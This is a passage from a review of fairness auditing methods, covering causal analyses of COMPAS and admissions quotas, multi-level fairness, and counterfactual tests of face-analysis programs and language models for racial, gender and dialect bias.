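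Narrower questions may produce more consistent results. Maasch, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination*, looked only for the direct causes of an outcome. They compared their own procedure with two existing ones, including PC, on the records of 6,150 Black and white defendants who had COMPAS scores. All three procedures indicated that the measured variables did not fully account for the link between race and the score. For actual reoffending, the new procedure consistently found no evidence of a direct effect of race, while the results of the existing two ranged from strong evidence to none, partly depending on how strict a statistical test the researchers used. On liver transplant data, PC's results showed weight as a cause of sex and blood type as a cause of age, both obvious errors.

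The new procedure avoids some of these mistakes, but its guarantee assumes that the data include every direct cause of the outcome, which is doubtful for COMPAS. ProPublica reported that the COMPAS questionnaire does not ask about race, so an apparent direct effect of race on the score probably comes from answers missing from the dataset. "Direct" here means only that the effect does not pass through anything the researchers measured.

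Zanna and colleagues propose that auditors attach a Causal Card to each causal claim. The card lists the claim, the decision it concerns, the graphs the auditor considered, and the important assumptions and omissions. It also records whether the finding holds under other plausible graphs, the claim's classification as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved, and how the institution will respond. Each claim gets its own classification because one graph can support some conclusions well and others badly.

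For the two-area example, the auditor might record on a card that 10 points of the gap remain after standardising by area, that only two areas were available to work with, and that the claim of unequal treatment is assumption-sensitive. The health service could then collect exact addresses and, in the meantime, review a sample of patients' notes.

Nobody has yet tested whether auditors or managers would use the cards well. Zanna and colleagues also give no general rule for deciding which alternative graphs are plausible enough to include, so a company could add a far-fetched graph and declare an embarrassing finding unresolved. They recognise that institutions may exaggerate uncertainty to delay acting, and suggest that when the possible harm is serious, uncertainty can be a reason for more caution about using the system.

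### Who decides which paths are legitimate

An auditor could not tell which paths are fair even from a perfect causal graph. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, define bias as an unjustified direct causal effect, and say that whether an effect is justified is an ethical question that can't be answered with data.

One of their examples is Griggs v. Duke Power, in which the court ruled that the company's business needs did not justify requiring a high-school diploma. Race affected who had a diploma, and the diploma affected who got a job. A hospital that hires only surgeons with medical degrees could have the same causal graph, with arrows of the same strength, but few people would object because the job requires the degree.

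People can also place the unfairness at different steps of the same causal path. Traag and Waltman note that when an insurer refuses customers in a mostly Black neighbourhood, its use of zip codes may be unjustified. Even if zip codes were a fair basis for insurance, the outcome would still be unfair if landlords had kept Black tenants out of other neighbourhoods. An auditor of the insurer might therefore object to the use of zip codes, while an auditor of the housing market might object to the exclusion of tenants.

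Technical papers generally leave it to others to decide which causal paths are unfair. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) says that the choice depends on ethical standards, the field and what the variables mean. Plečko and Bareinboim draw on US law, under which an employer can defend a rule that disadvantages one group by showing that the business needs it. Zanna and colleagues want specialists in the field, lawyers and the people affected to take part, so that the analyst who draws the causal graph does not decide alone.

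The answer may also depend on whose conduct is under review. In the two-area example, a doctor who treats patients from both areas could reasonably say that the 15 points due to area are not the doctor's fault, but the health service that decides where to put clinics could not. If the service classed area as a legitimate path and reported only the remaining 10 points, it would omit its own share of the gap. Publishing both numbers would let readers who disagree about area reach their own conclusions.

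## Formal models built on neighbourhood and other social conditions

Causal methods that start from group membership treat a person's neighbourhood as a step between the group and the decision. Two formal models start from the social condition instead. The first describes what decision a person would have received with a better neighbourhood and a different personal attribute. The second describes how a racial quota affects applicants from a poor region who don't belong to the favoured group.

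### Fairness at two levels

Mhasawade and Chunara (2021), in *Causal Multi-Level Fairness*, distinguish individual sensitive attributes from macro-level ones, which describe something larger than a person, such as a neighbourhood or a country. In their example, a health service predicts who smokes to decide whom to help. The macro attribute is the socioeconomic status of the person's neighbourhood, and the individual attribute is the racial discrimination the person perceives.

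In their causal graph, neighbourhood status affects other local resources, perceived discrimination, and personal characteristics such as body-mass index. All three directly affect smoking, and perceived discrimination also affects the personal characteristics. The arrow here runs from the area to the individual attribute, whereas in the two-area example it ran from group to area. This is possible because a neighbourhood can change how much discrimination people face, though it can't change their race.

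A decision has multi-level fairness if the person would have received the same decision in a world where they had the advantaged value of both attributes. A decision can therefore be unfair to someone who faces no discrimination but lives in a poor neighbourhood, and this unfairness would not show up in an analysis of discrimination alone. As with other path-specific effects, researchers can treat only some of the causal paths as unfair.

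Suppose they object only to the paths that run through personal characteristics. A poor neighbourhood raises some characteristic by 0.4 units, discrimination raises it by 0.3, and each unit adds 0.5 to the predicted outcome. For a person with both disadvantages, the unfair part of the prediction is

0.5 × (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.35.

A correction for discrimination alone removes 0.15 and leaves 0.20, which Mhasawade and Chunara call residual unfairness. Their method subtracts the whole 0.35. Their printed formula subtracts the same amount from everyone's prediction, which would leave the differences between people unchanged. The full deduction makes sense only for people with both disadvantages, and others need a smaller deduction or none.

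### Why the neighbourhood must come first

The method works only if no unmeasured factor influences both attributes, and if individual variables do not cause the macro attribute. Mhasawade and Chunara therefore exclude averages such as mean neighbourhood income. A resident's own income is part of that average, so the graph would need arrows in both directions between the person and the neighbourhood, and their method can't handle loops. They allow properties that aren't calculated from individual records, such as regulations, the political regime or nationality.

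This rule excludes more than they seem to intend. Their list of permitted properties includes population density and income inequality, which both depend on who lives in a place. Their main example, neighbourhood socioeconomic status, is also doubtful, because researchers usually calculate it from residents' incomes, schooling and jobs. The same is true of the ADI. The rule can even exclude school funding where schools depend on local property taxes, since richer residents own more valuable houses.

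A neighbourhood property can also depend on a person's own circumstances without being an average. People with more money have more choice about where to live, so their income affects which neighbourhood's conditions are recorded for them. Even if no single resident influences a city's air-quality rules, a resident who can afford to leave a polluted district will have cleaner air on their record.

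### Residual unfairness in two experiments

To test the method, Mhasawade and Chunara generated ten datasets of 2,000 people from their own graph. They corrected the predictions in several ways, then compared each person's prediction with the one that person would have received with different sensitive attributes. A fair model should show no difference. When they corrected for discrimination alone, or treated the neighbourhood as one more individual attribute, the average difference was still 0.7 to 0.9. The multi-level correction brought it close to zero, but accuracy fell from 94.5% to 91.5%.

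The data came from the same kind of equations that the method assumes, and the researchers chose effects strong enough to make differences easy to see. The experiment is good evidence that the method can work when the graph is right, but it provides little evidence about the size of residual unfairness in real neighbourhoods.

One comparison is also puzzling. A model that corrected for both attributes but omitted the arrow from neighbourhood to discrimination did about as badly as the others. Omitting the arrow should not have changed the correction, because the formula for the unfair effect sets both attributes at once and the arrow's strength drops out, as it did from the calculation above. The two models may have differed in some other way.

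The second experiment used the Adult benchmark, which covers 48,842 people, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Mhasawade and Chunara used nationality as the macro attribute, and sex and marital status as the individual attributes. They estimated an unfair effect of 3.716 for sex alone and 10.65 for all three attributes together. Accuracy was 78.87% after the correction for sex and 77.92% after the full correction. Predictions matched those of the fair model only when the correction covered both macro and individual attributes.

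The small loss of accuracy is encouraging, but the larger effect is hard to interpret. The model multiplies a number for nationality by a single coefficient, and the most common nationality has the value 39. These numbers appear to be codes for a list of countries, so the estimated effect probably depends on the order of the list. Nationality is also an odd substitute for neighbourhood, because it is a personal legal status, and two Mexican citizens in the data may live in very different places.

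### A quota in a rich and a poor region

Tang and colleagues use a model of college admissions to argue that a race-based remedy can create a new injustice between regions. In the model, applicants live in a rich or a poor region. Minority applicants are fewer overall than majority applicants and more likely to live in the poor region. Within each region, race is unrelated to academic preparedness, so both groups have the same distribution of scores. At every score, the share of applicants who reach it is at least as large in the rich region as in the poor one.

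The college reserves places for minority applicants. A weight, η, sets how many: if η is 1, they get places in proportion to their numbers, and if it is 1.5, they get half as many again. The harm in question is that majority applicants from the poor region need a higher score than minority applicants from the rich region. Let F_rich(s) and F_poor(s) be the shares of each region's applicants who score at least s. With m minority and M majority applicants, the theorem says that this harm occurs unless

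the largest value of F_rich(s) / F_poor(s), over all scores s, is at least η / (1 + (1 − η) × m/M).

If a college has 100 places for 200 minority applicants and 800 majority applicants, a proportional share for the minority applicants is 20 places. With η at 1.5 they get 30, so the college admits 15% of them and 8.75% of the majority applicants, who get the other 70 places. The right-hand side is 1.5 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.25), or about 1.71, which is 15% divided by 8.75%. According to the theorem, the harm is unavoidable unless there is some score that applicants from the rich region are at least 1.71 times as likely to reach.

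Tang and colleagues conclude that a larger quota makes the harm harder to avoid, since raising η to 2 raises the bound to about 2.67. They also argue that, paradoxically, the harm becomes more likely as the inequality between the regions shrinks. If that were right, a quota would be most likely to harm applicants from the poor region just as their region was catching up.

### Necessary but not sufficient

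The condition is necessary but not sufficient for avoiding the harm, because the theorem uses the largest ratio at any score, while only the ratio at one particular score matters. Suppose 15% of applicants in the rich region score at least 85, so the cut-off for minority applicants there is 85. If the college admits 8.75% of the majority applicants from the poor region, their cut-off is no higher than 85 only if at most 8.75% of that region reaches 85. The ratio at 85 therefore has to be at least 1.71.

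A high ratio at a different score doesn't help. For example, 2% of the rich region and 1% of the poor region might score at least 98, a ratio of 2, while 15% and 12% score at least 85, a ratio of only 1.25. The theorem's condition would hold, but majority applicants from the poor region would still face the stricter cut-off. If scores followed two bell curves of equal width with different averages, the ratio would rise without limit as scores increased. Any regional gap, however small, would then satisfy the condition, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

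### An extra assumption in the proof

A more serious problem with the paradox is that the proof in the appendix sets each group's admission rate to be the same in both regions, at 15% for minority applicants and 8.75% for majority applicants. A quota fixes only the total number of places for each group, and none of the model's stated assumptions requires equal rates across regions. These equal rates mean that the college uses four cut-offs, one for each group in each region, and already allows for regional inequality. The result resembles a top-percentage plan, which admits the best pupils from each place, run separately for each racial group.

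A college with a simple racial quota would use one cut-off for each racial group, wherever the applicants live. Minority applicants are more concentrated in the poor region, so the share of them who reach any given score is no larger than the share of majority applicants who do. To give minority applicants at least their proportional share of places, the college therefore has to set their cut-off no higher than the majority's, however much the regions differ.

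The table compares the two kinds of quota when 160 of the 200 minority applicants and 240 of the 800 majority applicants live in the poor region. In the rich region, 10% of applicants score at least 90 out of 100, 20% score at least 80, and so on. The table covers three cases, in which high scores are as common in the poor region as in the rich region, two thirds as common, or half as common.

| High scores in the poor region | Four cut-offs: minority, rich region | Four cut-offs: majority, poor region | Two cut-offs: all minority applicants | Two cut-offs: all majority applicants |
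|---|---|---|---|---|
| As common as in the rich region | 85 | 91.3 | 85 | 91.3 |
| Two thirds as common | 85 | 86.9 | 79.5 | 90.3 |
| Half as common | 85 | 82.5 | 75 | 89.7 |

With four cut-offs, the harm disappears in the last row, as the theorem allows. But nobody's chance of admission has changed. In every row the college admits 8.75% of majority applicants from the poor region and 15% of minority applicants from the rich one. The first group's cut-off falls only because the top 8.75% of applicants from a worse-prepared region score lower.

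With two cut-offs, the difference grows from about 6 points to about 15 as the regions become more different. The chance of admission falls from 8.75% to 5.1% for majority applicants in the poor region and rises from 15% to 25% for minority applicants in the rich region. This is the opposite of the paradox, so the paradox depends on the extra assumption.

The quota still hurts majority applicants from the poor region, though less than originally feared. When high scores are half as common in that region, a college with no quota and a single cut-off would admit 15 of them, and the quota reduces that to about 12. Most of the places that minority applicants gain come from majority applicants in the rich region, who lose about 12 places. Total admissions from the poor region rise from 25 to about 32, because most minority applicants live there.

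The paradox partly remains by one measure. Majority applicants in the poor region lose 3 places to the quota when the regions are equal and about 2.6 when they are very unequal, because fewer of them would have been admitted without it. But relative to their chance of admission without a quota, the loss grows from 12.5% to about 18%.

Tang and colleagues also prove, without the extra assumption, that if a college gives minority applicants a bonus instead of reserving places for them, and places are scarce, the bonus raises their chances more in the rich region. In the last row of the example, a bonus that lowered the effective cut-off from 87.5 to 82.5 would raise minority applicants' chances by 5 percentage points in the rich region and 2.5 in the poor one, because a larger share of those in the rich region score just below the original cut-off. In relative terms, however, their chances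 would rise by 40% in both regions, and the poor region would get four of the six extra places.

### Discrimination inside a region

The assumption that race is unrelated to preparedness within a region also affects what the theorem can show. Tang and colleagues present it partly as a rejection of the idea that race determines ability to learn, but one can reject that idea and still doubt the assumption. Teachers who expect less of minority pupils, or guidance counsellors who steer them away from advanced courses, would create racial differences in preparedness between pupils at the same school. The researchers acknowledge that such discrimination is important but leave it out to keep the model simple.

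Suppose a disadvantage that only minority applicants face lowers each of their scores by six points, in both regions. The college then has to lower the cut-offs for minority applicants by six points to fill the reserved places. It admits the same people as it would have without the disadvantage, so nobody outside the group is worse off. Yet a comparison of raw cut-offs shows six more points of harm to majority applicants in the poor region, even though those six points only offset the disadvantage.

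The theorem's ratio no longer applies either, because a single curve for each region can't describe both groups. An auditor would need four curves, and would have to judge how much of the difference between neighbours comes from unfair treatment. The case against the quota is also weaker, because it depends largely on majority applicants in the poor region facing the same obstacles as their minority neighbours, and they no longer do.

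### Social Determinant Parity

Tang and colleagues propose Social Determinant Parity as a measure of how people fare in different social conditions. If R(s) is the rate at which people in places with condition s receive a good result, then parity requires

R(s) = R(s′)

for every pair of levels s and s′. The condition might be school funding or a band of the ADI. A college that admitted the top tenth of applicants from each region would satisfy this exactly, with 40 places for the 400 applicants in the poor region and 60 for the 600 in the rich one.

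Racial parity does not guarantee parity between more and less deprived areas. In a test on US census data, Tang and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people had high incomes, constraining it to predict high incomes at similar rates for African American, White and Asian people. In one version, the racial gap fell from 13 percentage points to about 1. But the model still predicted high incomes for 69% of White people in the least deprived areas and 57% in the most deprived. For African Americans, the figures were 70% and 55%. Racial gaps also reappeared within areas. In the most deprived ones, the rate was 11 points lower for Asian people than for White people. An auditor who compared only the overall rates by race would have missed both patterns.

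Social Determinant Parity also doesn't guarantee fairness between groups. If the college admits the top tenth of each region, and high scores are half as common in the poor one, minority applicants would get 20 of the 100 places without discrimination. If discrimination lowers each of their scores by six points, they get about 15. The admission rate is still 10% in both regions, so the measure doesn't detect the discrimination. It would also miss the harm that the theorem describes. With η at 1.5 and four cut-offs, the college admits 11.3% of applicants from the poor region and 9.2% from the rich one, so the poor region appears to be doing well. But its majority applicants have a lower admission rate than minority applicants in the rich region, which an auditor can see only by breaking the figures down by both region and race.

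Equal rates are not always desirable. Because income is part of the ADI, accurate predictions of income have to differ between ADI bands, and forcing them to be equal would make the model wrong about people in each band. For a disease that is more common in deprived areas, equal rates of testing would leave those areas with too few tests. An auditor of a screening tool would do better to compare only people who have the disease, as in the two-area example. The measure is most useful for prompting auditors to find out why places differ, which fits Tang and colleagues' view that auditing should come before any attempt to adjust a model.

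### When neighbours affect one another

Acting on a gap between areas requires estimating what a remedy would do. Tang and colleagues' objection to existing causal methods matters most here, because effects on neighbours, known as interference, can make the estimate badly wrong.

In a hypothetical neighbourhood of 100 people, each extra $1,000 of a person's own income raises their health score by 2 points. Each extra $1,000 in the neighbourhood's average income raises everyone's score by 3 points, perhaps because better shops and surgeries open. Giving $1,000 to one resident therefore raises that resident's score by 2.03 points and everyone else's by 0.03. Each neighbour's gain is too small to notice, but together the neighbours receive more than half of the total gain.

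Now suppose an agency gives $1,000 to half the residents, chosen at random. The average income rises by $500, which adds 1.5 points to everyone's score. The recipients gain 3.5 points and the others 1.5. A researcher who compares the two halves finds an effect of 2 points and may conclude that giving the money to everyone would raise scores by 2, when it would raise them by 5. An individual-level study can therefore make a neighbourhood policy look much weaker than it is, even if the experiment is perfectly randomised.

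Interference also makes multi-level fairness ambiguous. A person might have had a better neighbourhood because they had moved, or because the city had improved their existing neighbourhood for everybody. In the first case the neighbours are almost unaffected, but in the second they may all need different predictions. Mhasawade and Chunara's method corrects one person's prediction at a time, so it fits the first case better.

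The effects can also form a feedback loop. If each $1,000 rise in a neighbourhood's average income eventually brings in enough new business to raise everyone's income by another $500, an initial rise of $1,000 leads to further rises of $500, $250 and so on, for a total of $2,000. A researcher can represent this loop in a causal graph by drawing a separate set of variables for each year, with arrows from this year's neighbourhood to next year's incomes and from those incomes to the following year's neighbourhood. This requires records of the same places over several years, but benchmarks such as Adult provide only one snapshot.

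### People who differ from their area's average

Area figures can also mislead an auditor about individual residents. In the two-area example, suppose that 90% of people with cars and 50% of people without cars get an early diagnosis, wherever they live. Everyone in the rich area has a car, but only a quarter of people in the poor area do. This difference in car ownership alone produces the original rates of 60% in the poor area and 90% in the rich one.

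The clinics in the poor area are no worse than those in the rich area, and its car owners do as well as anyone in the rich area. Epidemiologists call this an effect of composition (who lives in a place) and distinguish it from an effect of context (how the place affects them). An area audit gives the same two numbers in either case. The distinction affects the remedy, because a new surgery with the same poor transport links might help less than a free minibus to the old one.

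Averages cause more trouble when researchers use them to correct individual predictions. Adding the missing 30 percentage points to everyone's chance in the poor area would give car owners an impossible 120% and everyone else 80%, which is still 10 points too low. A linear model like Mhasawade and Chunara's, in which a neighbourhood has the same effect on all its residents, can produce this kind of error.

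An area's average describes individual residents less well as the area gets larger. The public census records that Tang and colleagues link to the ADI identify only areas with at least 100,000 residents. A very deprived estate of 5,000 people would make up at most a twentieth of such an area's population, and would barely affect the average if the rest of the area were comfortable. An auditor who sorted people by these figures would place everyone on the estate in a low-deprivation band, and their late diagnoses would be hard to see among the results of their better-off neighbours.

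## Experiments that change one feature at a time

Auditors find it hard to identify causes from records of real people, because people who differ in one respect usually differ in others. An auditor who can run the algorithm can instead change one feature of the input, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the output changes.

Suppose a lender's program approves everyone who earns above a certain amount and ignores postcodes. It approves 80% of applicants from one postcode and 50% from another, because incomes differ. A comparison of postcodes finds a 30-point gap, but if a tester swaps the postcodes on all the applications, no decision changes. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, writes the two quantities as

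Pr(Ŷ = y | P = p) and Pr(Ŷ = y | do(P = p)),

where Ŷ is the decision, P is the feature, and "do" means that the tester has set the feature. In the first, knowing the postcode also gives information about income. In the second, the tester has broken that link. The experiment shows what the program reacts to, though it can't show why incomes differ between the postcodes.

### Skin type instead of race

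In *Gender Shades*, the best-known audit by skin type, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. They did not alter the faces, but later experiments on faces tried to explain their results. They sorted faces by skin type because it varies widely among people who share a racial label, and because racial categories differ between countries and change over time. A test set of lighter-skinned Black Americans, for instance, would reveal little about how a program handles darker-skinned ones. Buolamwini and Gebru still thought racial labels were suitable for other data, such as records used to predict reoffending.

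Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale. Buolamwini and Gebru called the first three types lighter and the last three darker. The table shows the share of each group that the programs misclassified.

| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
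|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Grouping results by skin type alone would have been misleading for Face++, which made no more errors on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. Photo quality differed between parliaments, but the pattern of errors held among the 437 South Africans, whose photographs had the most consistent lighting and pose.

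Sorting this sample by continent instead of skin type would have produced almost the same groups and much the same result, because about 570 of the 589 darker-skinned people sat in African parliaments. Skin type has a bigger advantage where people of many skin tones share one label, as in the United States. The study compared existing photographs, so it could not establish that skin caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that darker skin might be correlated with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the programs' training data.

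### Synthetic faces with adjustable skin and hair

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) investigated that possibility with artificial faces in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. They worked at MIT, Caltech and Amazon, which sold face-analysis software. They made the faces with a generator, a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture of a face. Paid raters scored 5,000 random faces for skin colour, hair length and other traits, and the researchers used the scores to work out how to change the numbers to alter each trait. At first, changing one trait also changed others. Shortening the hair, for example, made a face look more masculine. The researchers then adjusted each change to affect the other traits as little as possible.

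They then generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Raters also scored these pictures, and the researchers treated the raters' judgement of each face's gender as the correct answer. The researchers removed pictures that were unconvincing or ambiguous and pictures of children or teenagers, which left 5,335.

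The researchers tested two classifiers they had trained. On photographs of parliamentarians, both did worst on darker-skinned women, as the commercial programs had. On the synthetic faces, changing skin colour had no consistent effect, but both classifiers made more errors on women with shorter hair. Age also mattered, though the researchers estimated its effect with a regression on the raters' scores instead of editing it. The regression also linked errors to gender, facial hair and make-up, but hardly at all to skin colour.

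Both results can be right, because very few of the light-skinned women in the parliamentary photographs had short hair. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 25% of short-haired women and 5% of long-haired women, regardless of skin tone. If 70% of darker-skinned women and 10% of lighter-skinned women have short hair, it will misclassify 19% of the first group and 7% of the second. An audit by race or skin type would find this gap and might lead a developer to add pictures of darker-skinned women to the training data. Balakrishnan and colleagues instead recommend adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races. But even if hair length explains the gap, darker-skinned women would still face an error rate 12 points higher, and an audit that reported errors only by hair length would not show this.

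The experiment does not refute *Gender Shades*, because skin tone may have affected the commercial programs even if it did not affect these two classifiers. The edits also changed features they were not meant to change. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard as well, which may be why long hair caused so few errors on men. Making a dark-skinned male face female tended to add earrings, which the researchers had not asked raters to record. If the classifiers used earrings to recognise these women, the experiment could have hidden a real difficulty in classifying women with darker skin.

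Two members of the team later extended the method to face recognition, which means deciding whether two pictures show the same person. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, generated 10,200 faces and combined them into 48,000 pairs. They varied pose, lighting, age and expression in the same way for every group. Three research systems were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces than on White ones. The generator changed race as a whole, including the shape of the face, so the result does not contradict the earlier finding about skin colour, and a developer can't use it to decide which part of the face to work on.

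### Hair and light in real photographs

Researchers can avoid artificial faces by selecting real photographs that match on the feature they are studying. This is weaker than an experiment because the selected photographs may differ from the rest in other ways.

In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) used police mugshots to study why face recognition software is less accurate for women. The software gives each pair of pictures a similarity score. The researchers measured the gap between men and women by d′, the difference between their average scores divided by the spread of the scores. They excluded bald people and people with facial hair, then matched each picture of a woman with one of a man whose hair covered nearly the same part of the image.

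With one widely used system, d′ for pairs of pictures showing two different people fell from 0.509 to 0.129 among African Americans. Among White people it fell only from 0.246 to 0.185, so three quarters of the gap remained. For pairs showing the same person, the gap almost vanished in both groups, but the researchers warn that few such pairs remained. In random samples of the same size, d′ for these pairs varied widely among African Americans, with an average of 0.305 and a standard deviation of 0.147. The evidence on pairs of different people is firmer, because their d′ varied much less across random samples, with an average of 0.503 and a standard deviation of 0.019.

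The software that checked for facial hair wrongly detected it on 68 of 100 clean-shaven African American men and 19 of 100 clean-shaven White men. An auditor who replaces race with a feature that software measures may therefore reintroduce a racial disparity through errors in the measurement.

Lighting appears to explain part of another gap. Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025), in *Lights, Camera, Matching*, compared mugshots of Black and White women. Here the White women were worse off, because two pictures of the same White woman tended to get a lower similarity score than two pictures of the same Black woman. When the researchers chose pairs of pictures with almost equal brightness, d′ between the groups fell by up to 46.8%. Choosing pairs by how brightness varied across the face reduced it by up to 57.6%. Overexposure was probably one cause, since many of the White women's photographs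 had large areas of nearly white pixels, where facial detail disappears.

Photographs can also be too dark. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) found that photographs of African Americans were darker on average and that faces of medium brightness contained the most information. Brightness depends on the lighting and the camera as well as skin tone, so a police photographer can adjust it for each person. An audit by race would have found a gap in the scores but would not have identified lighting as a possible cause.

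### Newer models and edits that change too much

Researchers can now use AI image editors to alter real photographs. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 48 photographs of people in six occupations. The researchers made ten versions of each, one for each combination of five racial groups and two genders, and kept the clothes, pose and background the same. They then showed pairs of versions to five AI models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked which person earned more, was better educated or seemed safer to approach.

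The disparities persisted even with the background fixed. The models tended to pick men as the higher earners and women as safer to approach. They often picked White men as the higher earners and seldom picked Black women. Chen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the pictures in opposite order, and discarded 19.2% of comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the study tested. Each edit changed the skin and the facial features together, so the test can't show whether skin matters by itself.

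Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, changed only the skin lightness of faces to test four programs that score picture quality. Developers use these programs to select training data for image generators and to choose among the generators' outputs. Each face appeared in its original form and in six versions with lighter or darker skin. On 54 synthetic faces, one of the programs, LAION-Aesthetics, strongly favoured darker skin. On 210 real faces, it slightly favoured lighter skin, and the effect was less than a sixth as large.

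On the real faces, this scorer mainly penalised alterations of any kind. It gave lower scores whether Xu lightened or darkened the skin, and the penalty was about as large when Xu altered everything except the skin. Without that last check, an auditor could have wrongly attributed the lower scores to skin colour. The other three scorers' results on synthetic faces did not reliably hold on real faces either, although they did not always reverse. These scorers are different programs from the gender classifiers, but the result is a good reason to repeat the 2020 experiment on real photographs.

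Image editors can also make unintended changes. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) found that editing models lightened the skin in 62–71% of the portraits they altered. The rate was 72–75% for Black and Indian people and 44% for White people. According to *TrueSkin* (2025), image generators tend to give people with braided hair darker skin, so a tester who asks for braids may also change the skin tone. Narrower edits reduce this risk. In *From Deception to Perception* (2025), researchers studying judgements of pain altered skin tone instead of race, because changing race might also have altered people's features and how much pain they appeared to be in.

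Even with perfect edits, an experiment tests only the features that somebody thought to change. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed the earrings only after they had collected their ratings. Tschantz points out that so many features correlate with a sensitive attribute that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and accuse almost any of them of being a proxy. Group comparisons help narrow the search. *Gender Shades* found that gender classifiers made far more errors on darker-skinned women, which gave later researchers a reason to test the effects of hair, make-up and skin.

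### Naming a race and writing in a dialect

Text is easier to edit than faces, because a tester can write the same content in two dialects. Sociolinguists have long used a similar method, the matched-guise technique, in which listeners judge recordings of one person speaking in two languages or accents without knowing the speaker is the same.

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024; also published in *Nature*) adapted this technique to language models. The researchers gave a model a short text in either African American English or Standardized American English and asked what the writer was like, what job would suit them, or whether a court should convict them. The texts did not mention race. In a separate comparison, they told the model that a person was Black or white and asked for adjectives to describe that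 person.

When the prompt named a race, the newer models mostly chose favourable adjectives for Black people. When the prompt contained African American English, the models associated the writer with strongly negative stereotypes. They also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs and more often chose to convict them or sentence them to death. An auditor who tested only prompts containing the words "Black" and "white" could have concluded that the models had little prejudice. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models' answers more acceptable, improved the answers about named groups but did not remove the negative stereotypes linked to dialect.

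An alternative explanation is that models respond negatively to any departure from standard English. Hofmann and colleagues tested other varieties, including Appalachian English, and found that this could not fully explain the results. They also found that a single feature of the dialect, such as the habitual "be" in "he be working", could be enough to evoke the stereotypes. The experiment is better evidence about screening tools that read what applicants write than about real harm in court, because no court decides a case by showing a model an unrelated remark by the defendant.

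The newest model in that study was GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so the effects may differ in size today. In a later study, *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) compared sentences in seven regional dialects with their standard German equivalents. They found a similar bias against dialect writers in all the models they tested, but unlike in the earlier study, the bias was larger when the prompt labelled someone a dialect speaker. Perhaps developers have trained models to be careful about race but not about regional speech. If so, an auditor can't assume that the indirect cue will always reveal more bias than the label, and should test both.

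A penalty on African American English falls mainly on Black people, because most of its speakers are Black. This is true even if, as a company might argue, its model reacts to dialect and not to race. That distinction may not hold either, since on Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view the way people speak can be part of what race is. But many Black Americans write to employers in standard English, and a dialect test would not detect a program that marks them down for their names.

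### Bias that earlier decisions carry in

Résumé experiments like Bertrand and Mullainathan's can detect a reaction to a name, but they cannot detect bias already in real applicants' records, because the researcher has made the records the same.

The economists Aislinn Bohren, Peter Hull and Alex Imas developed a way to measure both in *Systemic Discrimination* (2022). They define direct discrimination as the effect of the group label when the rest of the record is identical. Total discrimination is the difference in treatment between equally qualified members of two groups. Systemic discrimination is the rest of the total:

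systemic = total − direct.

Suppose men and women are equally able, but a first employer gives 60% of the men and 40% of the women an entry-level job. A second employer later scores everyone, giving 70 points to people with experience and 50 to people without, and deducts 3 points from women. Men average 62 points and women 55. A résumé experiment on the second employer would find the 3-point deduction. The other 4 points of the gap come from the first employer's decisions, which the second employer doesn't correct for.

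Bohren, Hull and Imas separate these parts with hiring experiments in which earlier evaluators' decisions about workers become part of the record that later evaluators see. The researchers can then compare how later evaluators treat identical records with how they treat equally qualified workers whose records differ because of the earlier decisions. An audit that compared men's and women's average scores would measure the whole 7-point gap in the example but could not divide it between the two employers. In the two-area example, an experiment that changed only the group on a patient's notes would detect the 10-point penalty but miss the 15 points due to area.

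The method depends on a measure of qualification that earlier discrimination has not distorted. Researchers can create one in an experiment by testing the workers, but employers' files rarely contain one. The timing of the measurement also matters. If the women without entry-level jobs learn less over the next five years, they really are less able by the end. A researcher who compares equally able people at that point will miss the harm from the lost training.

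### Re-scoring individual decisions

An auditor with access to a scoring program can run this kind of test on every person it has judged. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes re-scoring each person after changing what the paper calls protected proxies to the values of an advantaged group. If s(x) is the original score and s(x′) the new one, the shift is

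Δ = s(x) − s(x′),

so a negative shift means that the original values lowered the person's score. The audit flags a decision if the change would have reversed it.

Most of the "proxies" in the tests are demographic labels: sex, race and whether someone is over 40. Barach also trained the audited models, one on the Adult census data and one on the COMPAS records. The Adult model stands in for a hiring system, with an income above $50,000 counted as a decision to advance the candidate.

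| Data | Group | Average shift in score |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Men | +7.49 |
| Adult | Women | −7.95 |
| Adult | White | +3.55 |
| Adult | Non-white | −4.32 |
| COMPAS | White | 0.00 |
| COMPAS | Black | −1.21 |

The positive shift for men is hard to interpret because, if men are the advantaged group, the audit leaves their sex unchanged, and their average gain would have to come from changes to their race or age labels. The 15-point difference between men and women therefore mixes the effects of several labels and does not isolate the effect of sex.

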